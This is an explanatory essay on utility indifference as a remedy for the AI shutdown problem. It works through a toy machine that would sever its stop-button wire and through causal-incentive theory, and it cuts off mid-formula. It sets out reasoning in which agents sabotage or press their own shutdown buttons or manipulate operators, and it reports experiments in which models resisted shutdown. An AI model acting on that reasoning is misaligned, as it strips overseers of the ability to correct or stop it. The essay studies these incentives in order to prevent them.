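# Utility indifference as cutting the causal path through a correction signal

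## Why would an agent interfere with the signal that corrects it?

Utility indifference is a method for designing an AI agent so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing its own correction. A correction signal is any instruction from an overseer to shut down or to accept a change of goal. In the standard case, a human overseer presses a button and the agent should stop. The method belongs to the study of corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, use the word "corrigible" for an AI system that goes along with its creators' attempts to correct it, although a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist them. They study a deliberately small case called the shutdown problem, which is how to build a useful agent that stops when someone presses the button and does not meddle with the button beforehand.

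Most software doesn't have this problem, because a program that halts on command is easy to write. Soares and colleagues say the problem starts when an agent is capable enough to consider alternatives to halting, such as disabling its shutdown code, blocking the shutdown button, persuading its programmers not to press it, or building a successor without one.

### The arithmetic of a stop button

The usual model of a rational agent is a maximiser of expected utility. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that action. Soares and colleagues use a model with three steps. The agent acts, then observes whether anyone has pressed the button, then acts again. Its first action is whichever $a_1$ maximises

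$$\sum_{o} p(o\,;a_1)\; U\big(a_1,\,o,\,A_2(a_1,o)\big),$$

where $o$ is the observation, $p(o\,;a_1)$ is the probability of that observation after action $a_1$, and $A_2$ is the second action, which the agent picks once it knows $o$. The trouble is already there in the first factor. The probability of seeing a pressed button depends on what the agent did beforehand, so a maximiser treats that probability as one more thing it can adjust.

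Consider a machine with a stop button connected by an ageing wire. The machine scores 10 for a day's running and 0 if it is stopped. The operator presses the button with probability 1/2, and a signal that arrives cuts the power, so the machine cannot disobey it. The machine can only choose beforehand what to do with the wire. If it leaves the wire alone, a press gets through with probability 0.9. If it repairs the wire, every press gets through. If it severs the wire, a press gets through only via a backup, with probability 0.02. Repairing or severing the wire lowers the machine's score by 1, whether or not it later stops.

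| Action before the press | Cost | Chance that a press gets through | Chance of being stopped | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the old wire | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 |
| Repair it | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 |
| Sever it | 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9 |

An ordinary maximiser severs the wire. Severing reduces the chance of a stop from 0.45 to 0.01, and a day's running is worth 10, so the machine gains 0.44 × 10 = 4.4 before subtracting the penalty for severing. It would sever at any penalty below 4.4, and here the penalty is only 1. At that penalty, severing beats leaving the wire alone as long as the operator presses with a probability above about 0.11. Repair is the worst option because the machine would lose 1 to make itself easier to stop, ending up 1.5 worse off than if it had done nothing.

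The machine in the table scores only while it runs, so a lower chance of shutdown raises its expected score, even though the table has no term for survival. Soares and colleagues, following earlier work by Stephen Omohundro, argue that the same is true of almost any utility function, because an agent that keeps operating can usually achieve more of whatever its function counts. An agent that maximises U has a similar reason to resist a change of goal. Even if it learns that its programmers meant it to maximise something else, it still judges the change by U, and the change rates badly. Soares and colleagues also prove a general version of the wire result for their three-step model. If being shut down is worth little enough to the agent, it will give up some utility elsewhere to make a press less likely. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains the 2015 results in plain language and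 stresses that they follow directly from expected utility maximisation.

In the example, any penalty above 3.4 for severing the wire makes the machine leave it alone. But anything else that might keep the signal from arriving is still worth up to 4.5 to the machine, and the penalty covers only what its author thought to list. Soares and colleagues reject penalty terms for this reason. A penalty on deception, for example, gives the agent a reason to search for ways of influencing its programmers that fall outside the definition of "deception". They would rather the agent not run that search at all, even if they expected it to fail, and they think it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". Utility indifference is meant to remove the incentive to resist. It adds a compensating term to the agent's utility when it is stopped, so that being stopped and not being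 stopped are worth the same to it in expectation.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the negative result to a general model of sequential decisions under partial information. In this model, the agent has an off action, after which all rewards are zero, and a tampering action, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest ordinary one. The paper concludes that no single reward function whose discounted sum an agent maximises can meet all of the formal conditions of Soares and colleagues in every environment of this class. A particular reward function may still lead to good behaviour in a particular environment.

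### Where the argument needs help

The machine in the wire example knows what a day's running is worth. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the conclusion can flip if the agent is unsure of its own objective, using the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell as its example. In that game, the agent treats the human's decision to switch it off as evidence about what it ought to be doing. To see the effect in the wire example, suppose that running is worth 10 on half of all days and −30 on the other half. The machine cannot tell the two apart, but the operator can, and presses the button on exactly the bad days. Repairing the wire is then worth 4, leaving it alone 3.5, and severing it −10.7, so the machine repairs the wire out of its own interest.

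However, the reversal holds only if the machine is properly uncertain and the operator's presses are a decent guide to which days are bad. A machine that is certain the day is good is back in the situation shown in the first table. Soares and colleagues raised a related worry in 2015 with the example of an agent built to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, which is uncertain only about whether opiates or stimulants do this better. It would learn from people which drug they prefer, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop the drugging. Its designers made their mistake in how they told it to work out the goal, and its uncertainty covered only the means.

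Thorstad (2026) raises a different kind of doubt in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He criticizes the use of shutdown arguments to support claims about existential catastrophe, but some of his points also apply to the simpler case. An agent with many goals won't necessarily try to stay switched on just because doing so helps with one of them, since others, such as respect for what people want, may pull the other way. He replies similarly to a theorem by Elliott Thornley. Thornley's agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or press the button itself. Under six assumptions, it will reliably prevent the press whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed. One assumption is that the agent does not care, other things being equal, whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad answers that an agent asked to stop has learned something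 from the request, and may also mind disobeying it.

Thorstad disputes the entries in the table. If the machine has enough of a stake in the operator's wishes, it no longer gains by cutting the wire. That seems right, but it is still true that an agent that scores as this one does will cut the wire. The evidence so far is mixed on whether real systems score like this. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen models solve mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting once they were given an explanation of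 how to comply. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a newer method for turning existing task benchmarks into shutdown tests, cites the Schlatter experiment as a case of models tampering with a shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task. The arithmetic would lead us to expect such tampering, but muddled instructions would produce roughly the same behavior, and the DeepMind result suggests that they explain a good part of it.

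### Four things a corrigible agent does

Refraining from sabotage is only part of what Soares and colleagues ask for. On their account a corrigible agent does at least the following:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
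4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. Any agents it builds must be corrigible too.

The third and fourth criteria cause most of the difficulty for utility indifference because they require the agent to act. An agent with no stake in its button could satisfy the second by doing nothing, and would come close to satisfying the first. But a new wire for the button costs 1, and an agent that simply leaves the old one in place has not resisted anyone, even though one press in ten now has no effect. Similarly, an agent that writes a program to carry on its task may leave that program unconnected to the button without meaning any harm.

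In their mathematical treatment, Soares and colleagues replace the four criteria with five narrower conditions on the utility function. It must give the agent an incentive to shut down if the button is pressed, no incentive to prevent a press, and no incentive to cause one. It must favour building subagents and successors only in so far as they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal. This list keeps the fourth criterion, at least for new agents, but doesn't mention repair. The first condition does not clearly require repair, because a machine with a frayed wire still shuts down whenever it learns of a press. Thorstad sets aside manipulation, repair and preservation, and deals only with issues close to the first criterion.

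### Causes, observations and do()

The table shows which action the machine chooses, but it doesn't separate the routes by which each action affects the score. Separating them requires a causal model and a distinction between observing that something is true and making it true.

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses a lawn to explain the distinction between observing a variable and setting it. A sprinkler is on half the time. The grass is healthy 90% of the time when the sprinkler is on and 10% of the time when it is off. Someone who sees healthy grass should conclude that the sprinkler is on with probability 0.9. But if they dig up the lawn and plant healthy grass, they learn nothing about the sprinkler, so the probability stays at 0.5. This intervention is written do(grass = healthy). Formally, do(X = x) replaces whatever normally determines X with the constant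 x and leaves every other mechanism in the model unchanged. In a diagram, this removes the arrows into X and keeps the arrows out of it.

Similarly, suppose the machine left the old wire alone and is still running. The chance that the operator pressed the button drops from 1/2 to 1/11, because most presses would have stopped the machine. If a technician had instead jammed the power supply on, the machine would be running whether or not the operator had pressed the button, so the chance would still be 1/2.

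*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) combines this kind of causal model with the influence diagram, a tool from decision analysis. People had mostly used influence diagrams to make better decisions, but the paper uses them to predict what a system trained on some objective will do. A causal influence diagram is a directed graph with no loops, whose nodes are decisions, utilities and ordinary variables. An arrow into a decision means that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's start when it decides; any other arrow means direct causal influence. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. The diagram can also have a full model behind it, in which a function sets each variable from its parents and its own random input. Since all the randomness comes from these inputs, one can hold them fixed, change one thing, and work out what would have happened instead.

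Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use such a diagram to define a general shutdown problem. It contains the path

D1 → H → D2 → S → U,

where each arrow may stand for a chain of several steps. D1 is what the agent does before the human has decided whether to ask for shutdown. H is the request, with H=0 for "shut down" and H=1 for "carry on". D2 is what the agent does after the request, S records whether it has in fact shut down (S=0 means that it has), and U is utility. Other arrows may skip along the line, for instance from D1 straight to S.

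An agent that decides to stop normally stops, but Carey and Everitt keep D2 separate from S to allow for two cases where the decision and the outcome differ. If the agent used D1 to set up subagents that ignore the button, it may obey the request and S will still be 1, because S counts the subagents too. Or the human may be able to cut the power, so that the request shuts the agent down whatever it does at D2. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. It might steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, in which case D1 influences H. Or it might open a new chat window after receiving the request.

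The wire machine is a plug-pulling case, so D2 does nothing. Its diagram needs one extra node between H and S for whether the signal reaches the power switch. Arrows lead into this node from H and D1, because arrival depends on both the operator's press and the state of the wire. Arrival determines S, and S affects U. Another arrow runs from D1 to U, because repairing or severing the wire reduces U by 1. The general definition also includes an arrow from D1 to H, since an operator might notice a cut wire and react, but it is optional here because the operator in this example presses half the time regardless.

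Carey and Everitt let the last node, U, be the human's utility, because they want to know whether the human ends up better off. To study what the agent has reason to do, we have to let U be the agent's own score, as in the wire example.

### The instrumental control incentive

With the diagram in hand one can ask of any variable whether the agent's influence on it matters to the agent's score. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive, and they define it by a counterfactual inside a counterfactual. Let X be the variable and d some alternative action. Write X_d for the value X would have taken if the agent had done d. Now let the agent do what it really does, but set X by hand to X_d. The utility that results is written $U_{X_d}$. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, given what the agent observes ($pa^D$), if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$

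$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,U_{X_d} \mid pa^D\,\big] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,U \mid pa^D\,\big].$$

Would the agent's expected score change if its choice affected X as though it had chosen differently, but affected everything else as before?

The wire machine's optimal action is to sever the wire, which gives an expected score of 8.9. In the test for an incentive on the signal's arrival, X is arrival and d is leaving the wire alone. The machine still loses 1 point for severing, but signals now arrive as they would have over the intact wire, so it stops with probability 0.45 and its expected score is 0.55 × 10 − 1 = 4.5. Because this differs from 8.9, the machine has an instrumental control incentive on arrival. The same test on the operator's press, H, leaves the score at 8.9, because the operator would have pressed on the same days if the machine had left the wire alone. The machine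 therefore has no instrumental control incentive on H in this example.

The definition identifies influence that matters to the score, but meeting it doesn't mean the machine will commit sabotage. Suppose severing the wire took 5 points off the machine's score. Its expected score would then be 4.9 if it severed the wire and 5.5 if it left the wire alone, so it would do better to leave it alone. It would still have an incentive to influence whether signals arrive, because its expected score would be 9.9 if they arrived as rarely as they do over a severed wire and it lost no points. Like the fine earlier, the large deduction stops the sabotage without removing the reason for it.

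Checking the definition requires numbers that designers often lack, so Everitt and colleagues prove a test that needs only the arrows. A diagram with a single decision D admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from D through X to a utility node U. If there is no such path, then either D cannot affect X or X cannot affect U, and in both cases replacing X with X_d leaves the utility unchanged. For the other direction, they construct a model for any diagram that has the path. Every variable along the path copies the one before it, all other variables are fixed at 0, and the agent scores 1 by choosing 1. Replacing X with the value it would have had under the choice 0 reduces the score to 0.

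Their example is a system that recommends posts and scores by clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence the clicks, so the test leaves open an incentive to shift those opinions. The opinions the user held beforehand are different. The system might do very well if it could change them, but no arrow leads there from its decision, and the test rules the incentive out. It also rules out incentives on mere side effects, variables that the agent changes but that never feed back into its score. (A companion notion, the impact incentive, does count side effects.)

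The proof shows that a missing path rules out an incentive whatever the numbers, while a path that is present means only that some set of numbers would produce one. The wire diagram has a path from D1 through H to U, so it allows an incentive on the press, yet the calculation above found none. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. The 4.4 units at stake in severing come from the probabilities and payoffs, and the arrows would be the same for a machine with a thousandth as much to gain. Carey adds that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is actually present when the graph allows one.

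The same caution applies to recent uses of the test. *MONA* (2025), which proposes training reinforcement learning agents (systems that learn from rewards) to optimise only one step ahead, restates the test to compare two kinds of agent. It concludes that, for a given action, an ordinary learner has a control incentive on all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has none beyond the current step. The path test fully supports the claim about MONA agents, but it shows only that an ordinary learner could have the incentive.

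The theorem covers diagrams with one decision, but a shutdown diagram has two, and the incentive at one can depend on what the agent does at the other. Carey illustrates this with a combination lock whose two dials must both read 9. The second dial matters if the agent sets the first to 9, but if it sets the first to 8, no setting of the second will open the lock. Carey therefore treats one decision as an ordinary variable and applies the path test to the other. If there is no path, the agent has no incentive of this kind at the tested decision, whatever policy it follows at the other.

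Even a clear finding that no path exists holds only for the diagram as drawn. Carey describes a simple learner that estimates how much reward each action will bring, then picks the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram treats the whole learner as the agent, scored on reward, the future state of its environment lies on a path to utility. If it treats only the part that picks the action as the agent, scored on the estimate, the future state is a side effect that is not on any path to utility. The machine is physically the same in both cases, and any harmful influence it has on the future state may be just as finely tuned to its objective. A report that a path has been removed may therefore reflect a change in the diagram rather than in the agent.

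There is little room for dispute about the wire machine's causal diagram, which shows that sabotage raises the machine's score through the route D1 → arrival → S → U. Severing the wire makes the signal less likely to arrive, so the power stays on more often, and the machine scores by running. The direct arrow from D1 to U carries only a deduction of 1, which counts against severing, and the route through the operator's press has no effect. Repair acts along the same arrows as sabotage, with the sign reversed. It raises the chance that a signal arrives from 0.45 to 0.5, so the machine loses half a unit of expected running in addition to the deduction for the repair.

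## How does utility indifference remove the reason to interfere?

The wire machine would have no reason to touch its wire if it got as much utility from being stopped for a day as from running for a day. Utility indifference is a method for setting the utility of being stopped. The right amount is hard to set because no fixed number stays right for long.

### A fixed bonus

Suppose the machine earns a fixed bonus every day a signal stops it. It can now also press its own button, but each press lowers its utility by 1. Its press travels along the same wire as before, so it works nine times in ten. The operator still presses with probability 1/2. The machine's expected utilities are then as follows.

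| Bonus for stopping | Leave the wire | Repair it | Sever it | Press its own button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.75 | 6.5 | 8.95 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 15 | 12.25 | 11.5 | 9.05 | 13.5 |

The machine still severs the wire with a bonus of 5, and it presses the button itself with a bonus of 15. Leaving things alone is the best choice only if the bonus is between about 7.7 and 12.2. This range shrinks as the penalties for interfering get smaller. If repairing, severing and pressing each carry a penalty of 0.1, the bonus has to be between about 9.8 and 10.2.

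Soares and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If the reward for shutdown is too small, an agent will accept some loss to prevent a button press, and if the reward is too large, it will accept some loss to cause one. The second failure could be much worse than a machine switching itself off for the day, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to get its programmers to press it. In their simplest model, a safe value lies in between, equal to the most utility the agent could get if nobody pressed the button. For the wire machine, that value is 10.

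But a bonus of 10 is right only while a day's running is worth 10. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery, which gives it a great deal to lose from a shutdown. The wire machine is in the same position when a big order comes in. If the order raises the value of running to 20 and the bonus stays at 10, the machine does better by severing the wire (18.9) than by leaving it alone (15.5). On a slow day, when running is worth only 2, it does better by pressing its own button (8.2) than by leaving the wire alone (5.6). The bonus has to change with what the agent can expect to gain from running, which its designers don't know when they build it.

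### From a detonator to a wire

The idea of a reward that adjusts itself comes from Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person ready to blow it up at the first sign of defection. A capable AI would disable the explosives before it defected. If it valued being blown up as highly as defecting successfully, it would have no reason to disable them, and its plan would be simpler without that step.

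Designers can't just set the two values equal by hand. They would have to know how the AI's utility function scores defection, and if they knew that, they could score defection at zero or minus infinity and do without the explosives. Armstrong's way round this is to attach the explosives to a random event X with two outcomes, such as a quantum measurement, where X = 1 almost certainly sets them off. He groups together all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Within each group, $E_1$ is the set of worlds where X = 1 and $E_0$ the set where X = 0. Writing $U(E)$ for the probability-weighted average utility of a set, the corrected utility function is

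$$v(\omega) = \begin{cases} u(\omega) & \text{if } \omega \in E_0,\\ u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0) & \text{if } \omega \in E_1.\end{cases}$$

If the explosion worlds in some group have an average utility of 2 and the others average 50, the correction adds 48 to every explosion world. This gives the two sets the same average without changing the differences in utility among the explosion worlds. Armstrong proves that, until X happens, the probability that X = 1 doesn't affect the AI's decisions. People can make the correction without understanding u, as long as they can evaluate and adjust it.

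Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes an occasionally suggested alternative to utility indifference, which is to make the AI believe that nobody will ever push its off button. He objects that "nobody will ever push the button" is hard to define, and that planting a false belief in a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable effects. Utility indifference changes the AI's values instead and leaves its beliefs accurate. Armstrong illustrates it with a button on a wire, where a random event either lets the shutdown signal through or blocks it. The designers have to define only that event, and they can make the chance of a block extremely small.

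Armstrong soon applied the idea to AI systems that only answer questions, whose answers might manipulate their readers. Suppose a random process has a tiny chance of erasing each answer before anyone sees it. The designers can then score every world as if the answer had been erased, even if people read it, so the system gains nothing from the effect of its answers on people.

### The payment, step by step

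Later work mostly cites the version in *Corrigibility*, a paper Armstrong co-wrote with three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which MIRI announced in October 2014 (*New paper*, 2014). This version drops the random blocker and compares a pressed button directly with an unpressed one. It also ties the compensating utility to the agent's first action, which makes the proofs short.

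In the notation of Carey and Everitt, the agent has a normal reward $R^N$, which applies when the human lets it carry on (H=1), and a shutdown reward $R^S$, which applies when the human asks it to stop (H=0). The construction works backwards from the second action. For each possible first action $a_1$, work out what the agent would do next if it maximised $R^N$ after H=1 and $R^S$ after H=0. (An agent that isn't sure whether a request came maximises a mixture of the two, weighted by its beliefs.) Then, assuming that it will behave in this way, set the payment to

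$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H=1;\, a_1] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H=0;\, a_1].$$

The first term makes up for what the agent would have earned if no request had come, so it has no reason to prevent one. The second term takes away what the agent expects to earn from the shutdown reward, so it has no reason to cause one. The agent's complete utility is

$$U = \begin{cases} R^N & \text{if } H=1,\\ R^S + f(a_1) & \text{if } H=0.\end{cases}$$

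When the agent chooses its second action, the first action is already in the past, so the payment $f(a_1)$ is a constant. Adding the same constant to every option doesn't change which option is best. Once the request arrives, the agent therefore maximises $R^S$, and it shuts down if $R^S$ rewards shutting down. This is why the definition isn't circular, even though the payment depends on the second action and the agent picks that action to maximise a utility that includes the payment.

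To see what the agent does before the request, take the expected utility of a first action and split it by whether a request comes:

$$\mathbb{E}[U; a_1] = P(H{=}1; a_1)\,\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H{=}1; a_1] + P(H{=}0; a_1)\big(\mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H{=}0; a_1] + f(a_1)\big).$$

Substituting the definition of f, the two $R^S$ terms in the last bracket cancel, and the bracket becomes $\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H{=}1; a_1]$. That is the same quantity that multiplies $P(H{=}1; a_1)$. Since the two probabilities add up to 1,

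$$\mathbb{E}[U; a_1] = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H{=}1; a_1].$$

The probability of a request has dropped out, so the indifferent agent would not give up any normal reward just to change it. It chooses its first action exactly as an $R^N$-maximiser would if certain that no request was coming, even though its own beliefs about the request are accurate. Carey and Everitt cite this result as Theorem 3 of Soares and colleagues, but in the published numbering it is in Theorems 4 and 5, and Theorem 3 covers only the shutdown after a press.

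The remaining term is an average over the cases in which no request comes. Because the formula conditions on H=1 instead of setting it from outside, an agent that can influence which cases are included may still gain by doing so. The wire machine cannot gain this way, since its operator presses on half of all days regardless of what the machine does.

### The wire machine with the payment

To apply the method to the wire machine, let the shutdown reward $R^S$ be 0 if the machine stops after a press and −100 if it is still running. Repairing or severing the wire reduces either reward by 1. The machine still has no second action to choose.

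| First action | Average $R^N$ if nobody presses | Average $R^S$ after a press | Payment f | Average total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the old wire | 10 | −10 | 20 | 10 |
| Repair it | 9 | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| Sever it | 9 | −99 | 108 | 9 |

With the old wire, one press in ten fails to get through, so the machine's expected utility after a press is −10. The compensation of 20 raises it to 10. Leaving the wire alone is now worth 10, while repairing or severing it is worth 9, so the machine leaves it alone.

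Without the payment, the machine severed the wire even though doing so lowered its utility by 1 unit. With the payment, it would leave the wire alone even if severing it lowered its utility by only a thousandth of a unit. The values also stay at 10, 9 and 9 if the operator presses on nine days in ten, or if the deduction for running on is 1,000 instead of 100. Goading the operator into pressing more often would also have a value of 9 if it used up 1 unit of utility.

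The balance holds only on average. If the machine leaves the wire alone and the operator presses, it ends up with 20 when the signal arrives and −80 when it doesn't. So after a press the machine is much better off stopping, and it would choose to stop if it could choose then. But it decides about the wire before the press, when the payment has already evened out the two cases.

Anyone who takes the algorithm from Carey and Everitt's paper should correct its last line, which prints $R^N + f$ as the utility after a shutdown request. The original equation of Soares and colleagues has the shutdown reward in that place. So does an earlier line of the same algorithm, which uses $R^S$ to choose the second action. With $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ for the rules by which the agent picks its first and second actions, the line should read

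$$\arg\max_{\pi_1,\pi_2}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi_1,\pi_2}\big[H R^N + (1-H)(R^S + f(\pi_1))\big].$$

The slip would matter to anyone who implemented the line as printed. An agent with a second action would keep maximising its normal reward after a request, so it would have no reason to shut down. The wire machine would receive 108 for severing the wire without the deduction of 100 that this reward is meant to offset. Severing the wire would then be worth 62.9 to the machine, compared with 15.5 for leaving it alone.

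### Why both requests must stay possible

Each half of the payment is an average over one kind of case, so if an action rules out that kind of case, there is nothing to average. The term $\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H{=}1; a_1]$ is the contribution of the no-request cases divided by their probability, so it is undefined (0/0) when that probability is zero.

Suppose an agent can make a shutdown request certain, such as by pressing the button itself. Its utility for doing so is the average shutdown reward plus f, and f contains the undefined average. A real program will substitute some number for that average. If the number is 12 after subtracting any utility lost by pressing the button, and every other action is worth 10 or less, the agent will press its own button. If an action instead makes a request impossible, the undefined part of f has a weight of zero and should not matter, but a program that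 calculates f first may still fail.

Carey and Everitt therefore assume that both values of H have positive probability under every policy. The assumption has to cover more than the policy the agent adopts, because the agent must score the other policies before it can reject them. Armstrong had noticed the zero-over-zero problem in 2010. He wanted a quantum measurement for X partly to avoid this problem and partly to keep the probability constant. With a random blocker on the wire, the signal always has some chance of failing, even if the agent is sure that somebody will send one. A very small chance is enough for the algebra to work, but the payment then depends on what the agent expects in a situation that almost never occurs.

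The expectations used to calculate the compensatory reward also have to be the agent's own. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) stresses that the calculation should use the agent's model of the world even when that model is wrong. Using the designers' estimates would cause trouble even if they were more accurate. If the designers calculate the reward as though running is worth 10, but the agent has reason to think it is worth 20, the agent is back in the position of the lottery winner.

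### From shutdown to changes of goal

A correction signal may also tell an agent to adopt a different goal, and Armstrong's 2015 paper extends the payment to that case. Suppose an agent is maximising a utility function u when a signal tells it to switch to v. As before, the signal has a minute chance of failing for good. Write u→v for the event that the change goes through and u→u for the event that it fails. On receiving the signal, the agent's utility becomes

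$$v - \mathbb{E}(v \mid u \to v) + \mathbb{E}(u \mid u \to u) + C,$$

where C is the sum of constants left over from earlier changes. Shutdown is the special case in which v is a shutdown reward. Armstrong proves that the agent acts as a pure u-maximiser before the change and a pure v-maximiser afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

One step in Armstrong's proof shows how odd this behaviour can be. Suppose an agent can add 5 units to u today or 6 units next week, but not both, and it knows that its goal will almost certainly change tomorrow. It waits for the 6, but by next week it no longer cares about u, so it never does the work. It doesn't plan for the change because the compensating reward stops it from treating the change as something that matters to u. Armstrong also accepts that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value in future for a tiny gain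 in what it values now. He calls this a feature of the setup, though possibly an undesirable one.

There is a difference between his payment and the one in *Corrigibility* that is easy to miss. A short online note, *indifference utility functions*, writes the payment for a button that changes an agent's goal as

$$\mathbb{E}(u \mid \text{Press},\ \text{change fails}) - \mathbb{E}(v \mid \text{Press},\ \text{change goes through}).$$

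Both expectations assume that somebody has pressed the button, and they differ only in whether the change takes effect. Soares and colleagues instead compare a world with a press to a world without one. For the wire machine, the two versions give the same values, because the machine runs whenever no signal arrives, whether nobody pressed or the press got lost. The values can differ when a press gives information about other conditions, as it would if the operator pressed only on bad days.

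By 2017 there were several such schemes, some for changes of reward and some for changes of policy. Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, observed that they all give the agent the same compensatory reward, the difference between what it expects under the old arrangement and under the new one. Later that year Armstrong and O'Rourke extended this analysis to agents that act many times and see only part of the state of the world. They distinguish three things that designers might want from indifference: a reward that depends on an event without giving the agent a motive to influence the event, an agent that behaves as if some event could never happen, and a smooth switch from one reward to another.

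Their running example is a robot at a concert venue. It first works at the door, where it gives wristbands to customers who are old enough to drink, and later works at the bar. Half of the customers are old enough, and a customer's looks indicate this correctly two times in three. At the door, the robot loses a point if it asks for identification. Humans also spot-check its decisions one time in a hundred, and it loses a point if they find that it got a wristband wrong. At the bar, it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses one for each drink it serves to anyone else. If the robot maximises its total score from both jobs, it gives everybody a wristband and earns an average of 0.99 points per customer. Going by looks would earn it about 0.5.

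The robot receives a compensating reward when it moves from the door to the bar. This equals the highest total it could expect under the door reward minus the total it expects to receive at the bar. An extra wristband still leads to an extra drink, but it lowers the compensating reward by as much as the drink adds. At the door, the robot therefore goes by people's looks, and at the bar it serves whoever has a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that, in general, an agent given this compensating reward is optimal for the old reward up to the switch and for the new one after it.

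Another of their theorems helps explain why the fixed bonus failed. If an agent gets the same constant reward whenever a certain event happens, and it cannot influence the event's probability, it behaves as if the event were impossible. The wire machine can influence whether a signal stops it, so a constant reward for stopping gives it a reason to interfere. It can't influence the operator, so a constant score on every day with a press, whether or not the machine stopped, would make it leave the wire alone, whatever the constant's size. But an agent with a choice after the press would then have no reason to stop, and the scheme would fail as soon as the agent could talk the operator into or out of pressing. The payment f avoids both problems because the agent still maximizes $R^S$ after the request and the payment depends on the first action.

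Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the agent also has no incentive to keep the compensatory reward itself, since deleting it would not change the agent's expected reward. This falls short of the goal in Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a website of AI alignment explainers, which is an AI that wants to preserve its switch and the way the switch works, even if it can modify itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting only a fraction 1 − ε of the new reward, so that the agent keeps a small share of it. They expect this to make the compensatory reward more stable and think the agent would probably still behave as their theorem describes. The share has to be small. When the concert robot gives a wristband to someone who looks too young, it risks an extra 1/300 of a point and gains nearly one drink's worth of bar reward. If it keeps more than about 0.3% of that reward, it will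 go back to giving everyone a wristband.

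## In what sense does utility indifference cut a causal path?

A machine that receives the compensating utility can still cut its own wire, and doing so still stops nearly every signal. The compensation changes only what the machine gains by cutting it. Utility indifference therefore leaves every causal arrow between the machine and its power switch in place, but removes the contribution that the path through the request makes to the machine's objective.

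This causal reading of utility indifference is nearly right. It holds for the wire machine, whose operator presses on half of all days however the work is going. It fails when the operator watches how the work is going, because the standard compensation term then does something slightly different from cutting a path.

### Blocking, paying and imagining

"Cutting" the route from an action through the request to the score can mean several things, and it helps to keep them apart.

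Designers can make the influence physically impossible. If the wire ran through a locked steel conduit, the machine could neither sever nor repair it, and its expected score would be 5.5 whatever it tried. But a day's running would still be worth 10 more than a stopped day, so the machine would benefit from finding any gap in the conduit. Soares and colleagues compare this sort of fix to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, so that it competes with the heating coil.

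Designers can instead leave the influence in place and cancel its value with an offsetting amount of utility. Under this method, which the 2015 paper uses, leaving the wire alone is worth 10, and repairing or severing it is worth 9.

They can also drop the payment and score each first action by what the machine would earn in an imagined world where nobody asks it to stop. No signal travels along the wire in that world, so the state of the wire makes no difference, and the three actions are again worth 10, 9 and 9.

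The payment and the imagined world are different methods, even though they give the wire machine the same scores. The payment averages over only the days when nobody happens to press. The other method averages over all days with the press taken away, so only the imagined world cuts the path in the strict sense.

### Scoring an action along some paths only

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give a general method for scoring an agent in such an imagined world. They start from "delicate state", a part of the world for which it is hard to write a reward and which deliberate influence can easily harm, such as a person's political beliefs. An operator's decision to press a stop button also seems to fit. If designers could write down exactly when the operator should press, they would need the operator much less, and a capable agent might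 talk the operator out of pressing.

Their definition of a path-specific objective builds on Judea Pearl's work on path-specific effects. It starts with a causal diagram, in which the arrows along which the agent's influence should count are marked, and a default action $\bar a$ for comparison. The objective scores a candidate action $a$ by how much utility changes when the effect of switching from $\bar a$ to $a$ travels only along the marked arrows. Any variable at the end of an unmarked arrow responds as though the variable at the arrow's start still had the value it would have had under $\bar a$.

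Suppose that the designers want to protect a set of variables Z, so they unmark every arrow that would carry the agent's influence into Z. Up to a constant, the objective is then the expected value of

$$U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}},$$

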